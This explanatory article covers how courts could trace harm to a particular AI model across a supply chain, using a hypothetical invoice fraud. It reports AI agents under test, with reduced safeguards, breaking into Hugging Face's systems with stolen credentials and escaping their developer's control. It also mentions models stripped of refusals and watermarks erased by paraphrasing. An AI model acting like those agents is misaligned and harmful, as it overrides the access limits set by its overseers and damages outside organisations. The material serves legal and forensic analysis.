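# Proving That a Particular AI Model Caused a Harm When Many Actors and Tools Were Involved

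## What a claimant has to prove, and against whom

To prove causation in a lawsuit, an injured person must show that someone else's conduct brought about the injury. When the harm involves artificial intelligence, the defendant is usually a company that trained, altered, hosted or sold access to an AI model. An AI model is a mathematical function, fitted to large amounts of data, that turns a request into text, images, code or actions. Few harms come directly from the model. A person makes a request, often through another firm's application, the model may use a search engine or other software, and then somebody acts on the result. A court deciding who must pay has to trace the harm back through these steps using whatever records survive.

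Most such claims fall under tort law, which lets people recover compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in the United States, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. For England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body chaired by a senior judge, published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms in July 2026. It offers guidance on existing law and, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, is not binding.

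In a hypothetical case, a clinic receives forged invoices that appear to come from its regular supplier of medical equipment. An accounts clerk pays $400,000 before the real supplier asks why its own bills are overdue. The fraudster wrote the invoices with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A fine-tuner, someone who trains an existing model further, had altered the model so that it no longer refused to write fraudulent documents, and a hosting firm ran the altered copy for paying customers. A web-search tool found the supplier's address, its usual prices and the name of the person at the clinic who approves payments. The fraudster then used a closed chatbot, one that a company runs on its own machines, to polish the English. The fraudster has disappeared with the money, so the clinic's lawyers look to the others involved for compensation.

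### The elements of a claim

To succeed in negligence, the clinic must prove four elements against each defendant: the defendant owed it a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been in the same position, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is a kind that the law compensates. A developer might breach its duty by releasing a model after too little testing, or by leaving too few staff to review warnings of misuse, but nobody has a negligence claim unless the breach caused harm.

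The clinic would have trouble establishing a duty of care. American courts recognise a general duty to take care not to cause physical injury, and they often extend it to injuries that a criminal inflicts with a dangerous thing the defendant failed to guard. They recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. In a similar example from Ramakrishnan, a negligent developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer, and under existing doctrine the consumer has no negligence claim against anybody. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty to cover a model doing something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, but it is unclear how far this would reach a model that merely helped a human fraudster. A real clinic might therefore lose before the court reached causation. If the forgeries had been prescriptions and a patient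 had died, the duty would be far easier to establish, and the causal questions would be much the same.

None of the firms in the chain has a contract with the clinic, so the claim has to be in tort. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026), a summary by Whittaker, a member of the Legal Statement's expert group, the firms will usually have agreed by contract which of them bears a loss. The defendant must be a person or a company, because an AI system is not a legal person in English law. For the same reason, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's failures as an employer is for an employee's. According to the Legal Statement, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but the developer of a general-purpose model will mostly escape liability for uses it could not foresee.

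In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, and can sue any business in the chain of distribution, from manufacturer to retailer. Some forms of liability are strict, so the claimant need not prove carelessness. Others, such as those that weigh a design's risks against its benefits, are close to negligence in substance. All of them require proof of causation. California's standard jury instruction on defective design, for instance, requires proof that the design was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

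US courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product". A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that a ride-hailing app is one, a California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms are not, and a federal trial court in Florida has treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Even if a model is a product, that might not help the clinic against the developer of the open-weight model, because product liability covers commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan considers it almost certain that giving a model away without a commercial motive falls outside it. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI inside a tangible object such as a robot, but pure software is unlikely to count as "goods". The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

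### Cause in fact and cause in law

Causation involves two separate questions, which can have different answers. Factual causation concerns whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. Courts usually apply the but-for test. Conduct is a cause under this test if the harm would not have happened without it. Proximate cause limits legal responsibility for harms the defendant did in fact cause. If the clinic would have kept its money without the altered model, the fine-tuner's work is a factual cause of the loss. If the clerk, distracted by news of the fraud, then crashes a car on the way home, the fine-tuner's work is also a factual cause of the crash, but few courts would hold the fine-tuner liable for the damage.

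The claimant must show that the breach itself caused the harm, a requirement tort scholars call tortious-aspect causation. If the developer carelessly skipped a safety test, the clinic must show that running the test would have led the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard that would have prevented the loss. Showing only that the clinic would still have its money if the model had never existed does little to help its claim.

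English courts also begin with the but-for test, and Whittaker reports that the Legal Statement's drafters see no particular difficulty in applying it to AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the Legal Statement's final version also expands on material contribution, the English rule that can replace the but-for test when several wrongs together produced one harm. The drafters' confidence in the test itself is reasonable, because it makes sense to ask whether a harm would have happened without the language model, but evidence to answer that question is harder to get.

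### How much proof, and whose job it is

The claimant must prove every element of the claim. In civil cases, the claimant's account must be more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins.

The civil standard of "more likely than not" is far lower than the criminal one, but a claimant can easily fail to meet it when causation has several links. Suppose the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that the altered model wrote the invoices, and 60 per cent likely that, if it did, the fraud would have failed without it. Each proposition alone meets the standard, but the probability that both are true is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which does not. Juries seldom do this calculation, but it shows why doubt about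 which model the fraudster used weakens every later step of the case.

In an American jury trial, the claimant must first produce enough evidence for the judge to let the jury decide, and then persuade the jury. Claims may be more likely to fail at the first step. Ramakrishnan considers a cyberattack that the attacker might not have managed without a model, and expects that in many such suits the evidence on causation will be so unclear that a judge applying the ordinary rules would have little reason to send the case to a jury. Courts sometimes relax those rules, especially when the defendant was clearly careless.

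Lawyers who litigate over drugs and chemicals divide factual causation further, into general and specific causation. General causation means that this kind of exposure can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation means that it did so in the claimant's case. Research may establish that a solvent can cause leukaemia without establishing that it caused a particular factory worker's leukaemia, since the worker might have fallen ill anyway.

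The same division applies to AI. For the clinic, the general question is whether models of this sort can help people forge invoices that an accounts department will pay, beyond what those people could manage with ordinary tools. Experiments on groups of people can answer it. The specific question is whether this model helped this fraudster, and whether that help decided the outcome. Answering it takes evidence from the episode itself, such as stored prompts, account records, or forgeries that the same fraudster made before using AI. Strong general evidence cannot make up for missing specific evidence, since a very capable model may have played no part in the fraud. Weak general evidence can also defeat a claim, because even a complete record of the conversation does not prove causation if models of this kind cannot do what the claimant alleges.

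Much of the general evidence would have to come from the developers, who know their models best but have the least reason to test them for dangers. A test result that documents a danger can later help a claimant prove causation and support a claim for punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant. Ramakrishnan sees the same pattern in litigation over toxic substances, where the prospect of being sued discouraged manufacturers from finding out what their products did.

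### Who is in the chain

Authors divide the AI supply chain in different ways. The Legal Statement's list runs from data providers through model developers, application developers and hosting suppliers to users and affected third parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses developers, deployers, users and "recipients", who experience what the AI does but have no part in producing it. The clinic is a recipient. But the European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user. Below, a deployer is a person or firm that puts a model into service for itself or others.

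| Actor | Controls | Knows or can record | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which texts or images go into the training set | Where they came from | What the model learned from them |
| Base-model developer | Training, built-in safeguards, form of release | Test results and known weaknesses; prompts and outputs if the model is closed | How others will use the model |
| Fine-tuner | Further training, which may strip out refusals | Its own training examples and purpose | What the developer's tests found; who later uses an open copy |
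| Host | The computers that run the model, and access to them | Accounts, payments, times, and prompts if it keeps them | What its customers intend |
| Deployer | Standing instructions, filters, audience, connected tools | The setting and the customers | Weaknesses that arose further up the chain |
| User | The request, and what happens to the answer | The purpose, and every tool that played a part | The model's limitations |
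| Supplier of search or other tools | The results it returns | The queries that reached it, and when | What the model did with the results |

One company can hold several of these roles. The firm behind the closed chatbot is its developer, host and deployer, so any record of the polishing is probably in one place. For the open-weight model, those roles belong to separate parties, who may never have dealt with one another.

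Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture of the system. Firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, often for commercial reasons, and sometimes do not realise they have created one. A risk may also arise only when components are combined. In the clinic's case, the search tool returned ordinary public information, and the model could not have named the person who approves payments without that tool.

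Scholars call AI harms hard to trace mainly because AI supply chains combine many actors with complex technical systems. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gives this as the reason but-for causation is difficult to establish. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that harms are difficult to connect to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

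Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, is more hopeful. He argues that an identifiable person or firm made a deliberate choice at every layer of an AI system, from the goal it pursues in training to the oversight after release, so a court can trace those choices and divide liability accordingly. Tracing them would identify defendants for the clinic, but not the difference each choice made. Hilbert accepts that present law has a gap on the shares owed "when many hands build one system".

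The opacity of AI models may be less of an obstacle to proving carelessness than it seems. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge a developer's testing and release decisions without understanding how the model works internally, just as they judge a driver's conduct without understanding the driver's brain. Opacity is a somewhat bigger problem for proving causation, where the claimant must connect a missing test to a particular output.

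### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an application, or lets other software use it through a programming interface. Some also let customers fine-tune a copy that stays under the developer's control. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights, change them and run them elsewhere. Open-weight models are not always open-source, because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code.

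Bengio and colleagues explain that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, their use is harder to monitor, and no one can recall the weights after release. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, cut off an account and correct a fault for all users at once. It can also log prompts, outputs, tool calls, times and accounts, and those logs may be the best evidence a claimant gets.

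A victim will often find it harder to prove that an attacker used a particular model if the developer released the weights, which can give developers a legal incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may find the open release itself careless.

Records may still exist when a model's weights are open. The developer of the clinic fraudster's base model did not see how it was used, but the fraudster rented the altered copy from a hosting firm, which may have kept accounts and prompts. If the fraudster had run the model on a laptop, any such records would be only on that laptop. Open weights also help a claimant because an expert can download the same base model years later and test it, whereas the developer of a closed model may by then have updated or retired the version at issue.

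The clinic's lawyers now face a series of questions:

1. Do logs, accounts or payment records show which model wrote the invoices?
2. If the records are gone, can the invoices themselves reveal it?
3. Would the clinic have lost the money without the model?
4. What can experiments on groups of people establish about this one fraudster?
5. How much did the base model, the fine-tuning, the web search and the closed chatbot each contribute?
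6. What if either model alone would have been enough?
7. Which rules help the clinic if the evidence it needs no longer exists, or sits with a defendant?
8. Does the fraudster's crime, or the fine-tuner's change, end the developer's responsibility?
9. How have claimants and AI companies argued these points in real lawsuits?
10. After all that, how much could the clinic actually establish?

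## Finding out which model was used from logs and other records

The clinic's lawyers begin with the evidence the clinic already has, which is the forged invoices, the email that carried them and the time it arrived. The email's technical headers may lead to the account that sent it, but they don't show which AI model, if any, was used. To identify the model, the lawyers must connect the email to somebody who was using a model around the time it arrived, and connect the invoices' wording to text that the model produced.

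### What each party records

A company that runs a model for customers usually stores two kinds of record. One is a short billing entry for each request, with the account or access key, the time, the IP address, the model's name and the amount of text that went in and out. The other holds the prompt, the output and any tool calls, meaning the searches or commands that the model issued and the results that came back. Companies tend to delete this content sooner. If only the billing entry survives, it can show that the fraudster's account used the altered model at a particular time, but not what the fraudster asked for or received.

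In the clinic's case, the hosting firm may hold both kinds of record for the first draft, and the chatbot's company may hold both for the polishing. The search supplier can confirm that someone looked up the person who approves payments, and when. If the host lets customers load their own models, its entry may give only the name the customer chose, so the lawyers will also need the stored model file.

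Many people use a model through an application run by another firm, the deployer. The deployer knows which customer made a request. Its records may also be the only ones that identify the model, since some applications send each request to whichever of several models is cheapest or best suited to it.

The user's own device can hold drafts, browser history, saved chats and the sent email. If the user ran an open-weight model on it, the weights may still be on the disk. An examiner can compute a hash of the file, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the version the developer published. A match identifies the model more precisely than a provider's product name does. A fine-tuned copy has a different hash, so an examiner can match it only if the fine-tuner published it too. The clinic's lawyers can't examine the fraudster's device because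 the fraudster has disappeared.

Agents, AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, produce far longer records. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks whether an agent may delegate work to other agents. An investigator needs a record of each such handover. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring can cope with agents' speed and scale, and argues that the law will need new technical infrastructure to make their activity visible.

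### Matching times and text

Suppose the host's log contains a 180-word covering letter that the altered model produced at 14:02, and the clinic received the same letter at 14:20. The match is strong evidence that the letter came from the model, because nobody would write the same 180 words by coincidence. A match on a common sentence such as "please find our invoice attached" provides almost no evidence.

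The order of events matters as well. Servers often record times in Coordinated Universal Time while email programs display local time, so comparing the two without converting them can make the output appear to come after the email it supposedly produced. The lawyers must also check whether the matching words appear in the prompt or in the output. If the clerk had pasted the letter into a chatbot to ask whether it was genuine, that chatbot's log would also contain the whole letter, but in the prompt.

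The fraudster's use of the closed chatbot to improve the English helps the clinic, because the chatbot's log contains both the draft, as the prompt, and the finished letter, as the output. With this log and the one from the altered model's host, the lawyers can trace the text from the altered model, through the chatbot, to the clinic's inbox, and see what each model contributed. If the host has deleted its log, the chatbot's log still contains the draft but does not show who or what wrote it.

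This step is much shorter when the police already know the user. Florida prosecutors reviewed chat logs between ChatGPT and the man they identify as the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, then opened a criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

### Where the trail breaks

The clinic learned of the fraud only when its real supplier complained about overdue bills, perhaps two months later. By then the AI company may have deleted the prompts and outputs. At the start of 2026, OpenAI kept ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, then erased them within 30 days. It kept most logs from its programming interface for up to 30 days. Anthropic's retention period for consumer chats was five years if the user let the company train on them and 30 days if not. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, or after 72 hours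 if the user had switched the history off. These policies change, so the lawyers need the one in force on the day of the harm.

Some companies keep suspicious material longer. Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep chats it had flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years, so records are more likely to survive in cases about weapons or hacking. A request to tidy the English in an invoice would probably not be flagged.

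Business customers can also sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or outputs after returning a response. The deployer may then have the only copy.

Even a complete log can point to the wrong person, because people share accounts and thieves use stolen ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) found that during the break-in the models used four accounts on four other services, with login details that had been exposed on the internet. An investigator who relied on the account names would have started with the four account holders, who were not involved.

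A company may update a model without changing the name that users see, so a log with only that name does not show which version produced the output. Knowing the version matters a great deal if the claim is that the developer released one particular version after skipping a safety test, but little if every version could have written the invoice.

The clinic's lawyers should therefore immediately write to every firm in the chain asking it to preserve its records, and then go to court for copies. In the United States they would use subpoenas. In England they could seek a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires someone involved in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose information that identifies the wrongdoer. Courts can sometimes hold a firm's destruction of evidence against it, but a firm that deleted a chat on schedule, before anyone complained, has usually done nothing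 wrong.

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered deleted ChatGPT conversations and most API logs, but excluded enterprise customers and those with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the two sides. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, and to keep saving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named.

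As a result, a ChatGPT conversation that a user deleted in July 2025 may still exist, while one deleted in July 2026 probably does not. A claimant in an unrelated case would have to ask a court for access. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order that OpenAI give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Chats in that form are suitable for a copyright case but of little use for tracing one fraudster.

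The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically. Both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, published after the original date, described the high-risk rules as still ahead. The rules would not help the clinic in any case, because a general chatbot that polishes a letter is not a high-risk system.

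### How investigators identified the models that broke into Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is a rare case in which investigators began with a harm and did not know which model had caused it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company used a log of more than 17,000 events, with help from an AI model, to reconstruct the timeline, list the login credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

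Hugging Face still did not know which model drove the agents, because its log covered only what they did on its own machines and the model was running elsewhere. It could not tell whether this was a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with none. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists behaviour that suggests an AI intruder, such as many actions in parallel, needless repetition and invented details in the logs. These signs can help rule out a human attacker, but they do not distinguish one company's model from another's.

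OpenAI discovered almost by accident that its models were involved in the Hugging Face breach. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff to a cybersecurity test they were running on OpenAI models, but they had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an account on an outside storage service, and alerted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August.

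The three matches are not equally strong evidence. Two intruders could in principle steal the same credentials, and OpenAI treated that match as making a connection possible. A shared storage account is harder to explain as a coincidence, and it is very hard to see why an unrelated attack would contain the name of OpenAI's server. Neither company could have made the comparison alone, since each held half of the records.

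On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had reduced their safeguards for the test. The unreleased model was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Working out which model did what depended on OpenAI's internal records, which Hugging Face could not see.

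The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate the findings, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the break-in, so it is adequate for identifying the models, but it leaves out the earlier warnings that a negligence claimant would most want examined. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

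Accounts of who noticed first also conflict. OpenAI's announcement credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had been unaware of the escape until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The August chronology partly supports both accounts. OpenAI raised an internal alert, but only six days after the break-in ended, and it linked the alert to Hugging Face only when the two companies compared credentials.

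### Why the attorneys general asked for the records

In a letter of 3 August, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve evidence while they reviewed the matter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, and that its inability to control its models might put their citizens at risk. They warned that a court could impose sanctions if OpenAI failed to preserve the evidence.

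The letter names eleven kinds of material. Some concern the intrusion, its discovery and the unreleased model. Others concern what OpenAI knew and might have done differently, including earlier break-ins, safety procedures for tests, staff complaints and notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves. A private claimant would need both, because knowing which model did the damage does not establish that a careless decision caused it. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model. If experts are to rerun the episode, keeping the model matters as much as keeping the logs.

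A request to preserve documents does not oblige a company to hand them over. Alabama followed with a subpoena, which *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced on 24 August. California sued OpenAI in November, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. A clinic that lost $400,000 should expect more trouble getting records than a state with subpoena powers.

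### When a provider names its own model

AI companies sometimes publish reports on the misuse of their own models. These reports can link a model to an attack when the victim's records can't, because the provider sees the prompts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. It judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, traced the operation over the following ten days, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. It could therefore trace the attacks from the accounts to the victims, whereas Hugging Face had to start from the damage it had suffered.

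In its report, Anthropic described what the accounts had asked the model to do and estimated that the model had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It published no prompts and none of the technical traces that defenders could look for in their own systems, and security researchers criticised the omission. A victim could quote the report against Anthropic in an American court, where a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. The victim would still need the underlying logs to show that it was one of the thirty targets and that the model's part made a difference.

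These disclosures depend on the company choosing to investigate and publish. Axios reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. No developer could produce such a report about a downloaded copy of its model running on someone else's computer.

### Whether the need for proof rewards open release

That difference is why Ramakrishnan worries that tort law rewards open release. Suppose a model will contribute to ten serious harms. Victims can prove its part in six of them if the developer runs the model and keeps logs, but in only one if the developer publishes the weights. A developer liable for every harm traced to its model would pay for six in the first case and one in the second, even though publishing the weights does not make the harms rarer and may make them more common.

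Ramakrishnan argues that a jury can find the open release itself careless. If so, the lack of logs is not purely an advantage for the developer. Even then, the claimant must still prove that the harm came from the released model, without the logs that would have been the most convenient evidence. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is not enough on its own to govern frontier AI, and calls for regulation under which public bodies or neutral experts would check developers' work in advance.

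The incentive is weaker than it appears from the arithmetic. Open release does not always remove the records, because a host may keep them, and a closed developer that wants fewer incriminating logs can more simply delete them sooner. Developers also need logs to detect abuse, and a log can clear a developer by showing that its model refused the request or that the user found the material elsewhere. But developers still have an incentive to delete logs, because a developer without them can often win by default.

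Developers give different reasons for publishing model weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, and that selling access to models was not its business. Customers also have reasons to want downloadable models. In July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the material. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Such a customer benefits when no provider keeps a log.

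The timing is also evidence that avoiding liability is not a main motive for releasing model weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, before American courts had begun to deal with the first large group of injury suits over such models. A developer with this motive would probably not admit it, so its silence proves little. The incentive could still affect a close decision, and it will matter more if victims start to win cases in which the provider's logs are the decisive evidence.

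## Finding out which model was used from the output itself

Even if all the logs are gone, the clinic's lawyers still have the forged invoices and the covering letter. They can check the text for a watermark, a statistical pattern that some AI companies build into their models' choice of words, or ask an expert to judge from the style which model wrote it. If the hosting firm still offers the altered model, they can also test whether it was built from the base developer's model. All of these methods sometimes give wrong results, and a court needs to know how often.

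### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "We would be grateful for", the words "prompt" and "early" might work equally well. A watermark uses such choices to leave a pattern that readers do not notice.

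*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes an influential watermarking scheme. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often than chance would predict. If only one word makes sense, the model still picks it, even if it is on the red list. The lists change from one word to the next, so the scheme doesn't consistently favour any particular word.

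Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. A person who knows nothing of the lists will use about γT green tokens in a passage of T tokens. The detector takes the actual count, g, and works out how far it lies above that figure, measured in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.5, each word is one token, and a 200-word passage contains 130 green words. Unmarked text would contain 100 on average, so the excess is 30. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 passages. The same 65 per cent share in a 25-word passage gives z = 1.5, which unmarked text reaches about once in 15 passages. A longer passage gives stronger evidence because the excess grows in proportion to length, while random variation grows only with its square root.

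Those odds assume that each word is drawn independently, but real prose repeats itself. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false positives than the formula predicts. An expert should therefore measure the false-positive rate on ordinary business letters instead of calculating it from the formula.

### Which companies mark their text

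Since 2024, Google has watermarked text from its Gemini products with a method called SynthID-Text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how the method draws several candidate tokens, uses the key to score each one, and picks one through a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each match. In its usual setting, the method leaves each token as likely as before and changes only the source of the randomness. Google tested it on about 20 million live responses and found no significant drop in users' ratings.

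Anthropic uses a version of the same method. In early December 2026, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed the models that mark their text, from the newest back to Claude Opus 3, though some older ones may not do so reliably if a customer changes certain settings. In October, OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union within weeks and to let API customers switch the mark on, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. ChatGPT text outside the European Union stays unmarked by default. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the mark out.

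The clinic should therefore expect no watermark in the altered model's draft. The closed chatbot may have left one when it polished the letter, depending on how much it changed. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the mark attaches only to words that Claude chooses, so correcting grammar and punctuation may leave too few of those words for the mark to be detected. If the chatbot rewrote the whole letter, its mark could be strong, but it would identify only the chatbot, not the model that wrote the draft.

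The mark also leaves out details a claimant may need. Anthropic's key can show only that Claude was probably involved, without identifying the user or the conversation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could use a separate key for each customer, or embed a short message such as the model's version. A version number would help claimants, but privacy is a good reason not to mark text with the customer's identity.

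### How often detectors find the mark

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarking schemes with courts in mind: the 2023 green-list method, a variant with one fixed list, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. They also cite a larger study by Liang and colleagues (2025). The table compares their results with two other sets of figures.

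| Test | Text | Share of marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues, open-source SynthID-Text | 200 tokens, unedited | 39% |
| | 400 tokens, unedited | 56–59% |
| OpenAI's figures for textGrain, from Rijo | 200 tokens on psychology | about 80% |
| | 400 tokens on psychology | about 95% |
| | A quarter of the words changed | 17% |
| Tamim and Khan, three schemes | 50 tokens, unedited | 17–30% |
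| Liang and colleagues, SynthID-Text | Unedited | 99.8% |
| | Moderately paraphrased | 49.8% |
| | Translated | 23.2% |

Nemecek and colleagues and OpenAI both set their detectors to flag 1 per cent of unmarked text by mistake. The clinic's 180-word covering letter is about 240 tokens long, so if it carried a mark and nobody had edited it, a detector might find the mark anywhere from two-fifths to four-fifths of the time. The gap between these rates does not prove that textGrain is the better method, since the tests used different models and subjects, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simpler detector than the trained one that comes with SynthID-Text. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) even argues, on theoretical grounds, that textGrain's design makes detection harder in return for less repetitive text.

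The invoices are a poor place to look for a watermark because they consist mostly of names, dates, product codes and prices, which the model cannot vary. Computer code has the same problem. Nemecek and colleagues found that detecting watermarks in code was barely better than guessing, and more than a quarter of the programs their models wrote were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

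Tamim and Khan's detection rates are low largely because their texts were only 50 tokens long. With γ at 0.5, a 50-token passage needs at least 40 green tokens to pass the z = 4 threshold they used for the green-list schemes. Their paraphrasing results are more worrying. Among texts in which a detector had originally found the mark, rewording by a language model removed it in all 141 runs with the two green-list schemes and in 58 of 59 with SynthID-Text. However, all 200 runs started from only 20 texts, and other researchers find that marks survive more often. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the plain z-score still found 42 per cent of marks after one round of paraphrasing and 24 per cent after eight, while an improved detector found 84 and 64 per cent.

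No single figure can describe how well watermarks survive editing. In the clinic's case, the chatbot paraphrased the altered model's draft, which might have removed any watermark the draft contained.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A fine-tuner may rename an altered model and conceal its origin. The clinic can sue the base developer only if it can show that the altered model came from that developer's weights. If the fine-tuner published the altered file, the lawyers can compare hashes, as with a log. Otherwise they need a provenance test, which compares how two models behave.

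*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether one model was derived from another. The test sends requests to both models and measures how similar their outputs are. Unrelated models also agree to some extent, so it looks for agreement well above that baseline. Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it classed as derived really were. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so the error rates may not hold for those models.

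A newer test, *Stemma* (2026), works when the examiner has full access to the original model but can only exchange text with the suspect one. That fits the clinic's position, since anybody can download the base model but the altered copy is on the hosting firm's machines. The test assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to defeat it, though a fine-tuner who sells a model for fraud might well have done that.

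These tests compare models, so a positive result would not establish that the altered model wrote the clinic's letter. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) proposes a method that can start from text alone. Examples used late in training leave stronger traces in a model than those used early. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, and a text fits the late ones better than the early ones, the text probably came from that model or one derived from it. The examiner needs the order of the training examples, which few people outside the developer will have.

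Having too little text can be another obstacle. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) treats attribution as a statistical test on a collection of outputs, and counts 1,000 code samples as a small number. Police who had seized a fraudster's entire output might have that many, but the clinic has a few invoices and a letter.

### Attribution from style

Style can at least show whether any AI wrote the text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI models one document at a time and had them judge who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the wholly AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people. Text that a person drafted and a model polished was harder to identify. In a smaller sample, the best model got about 81 per cent of those texts right.

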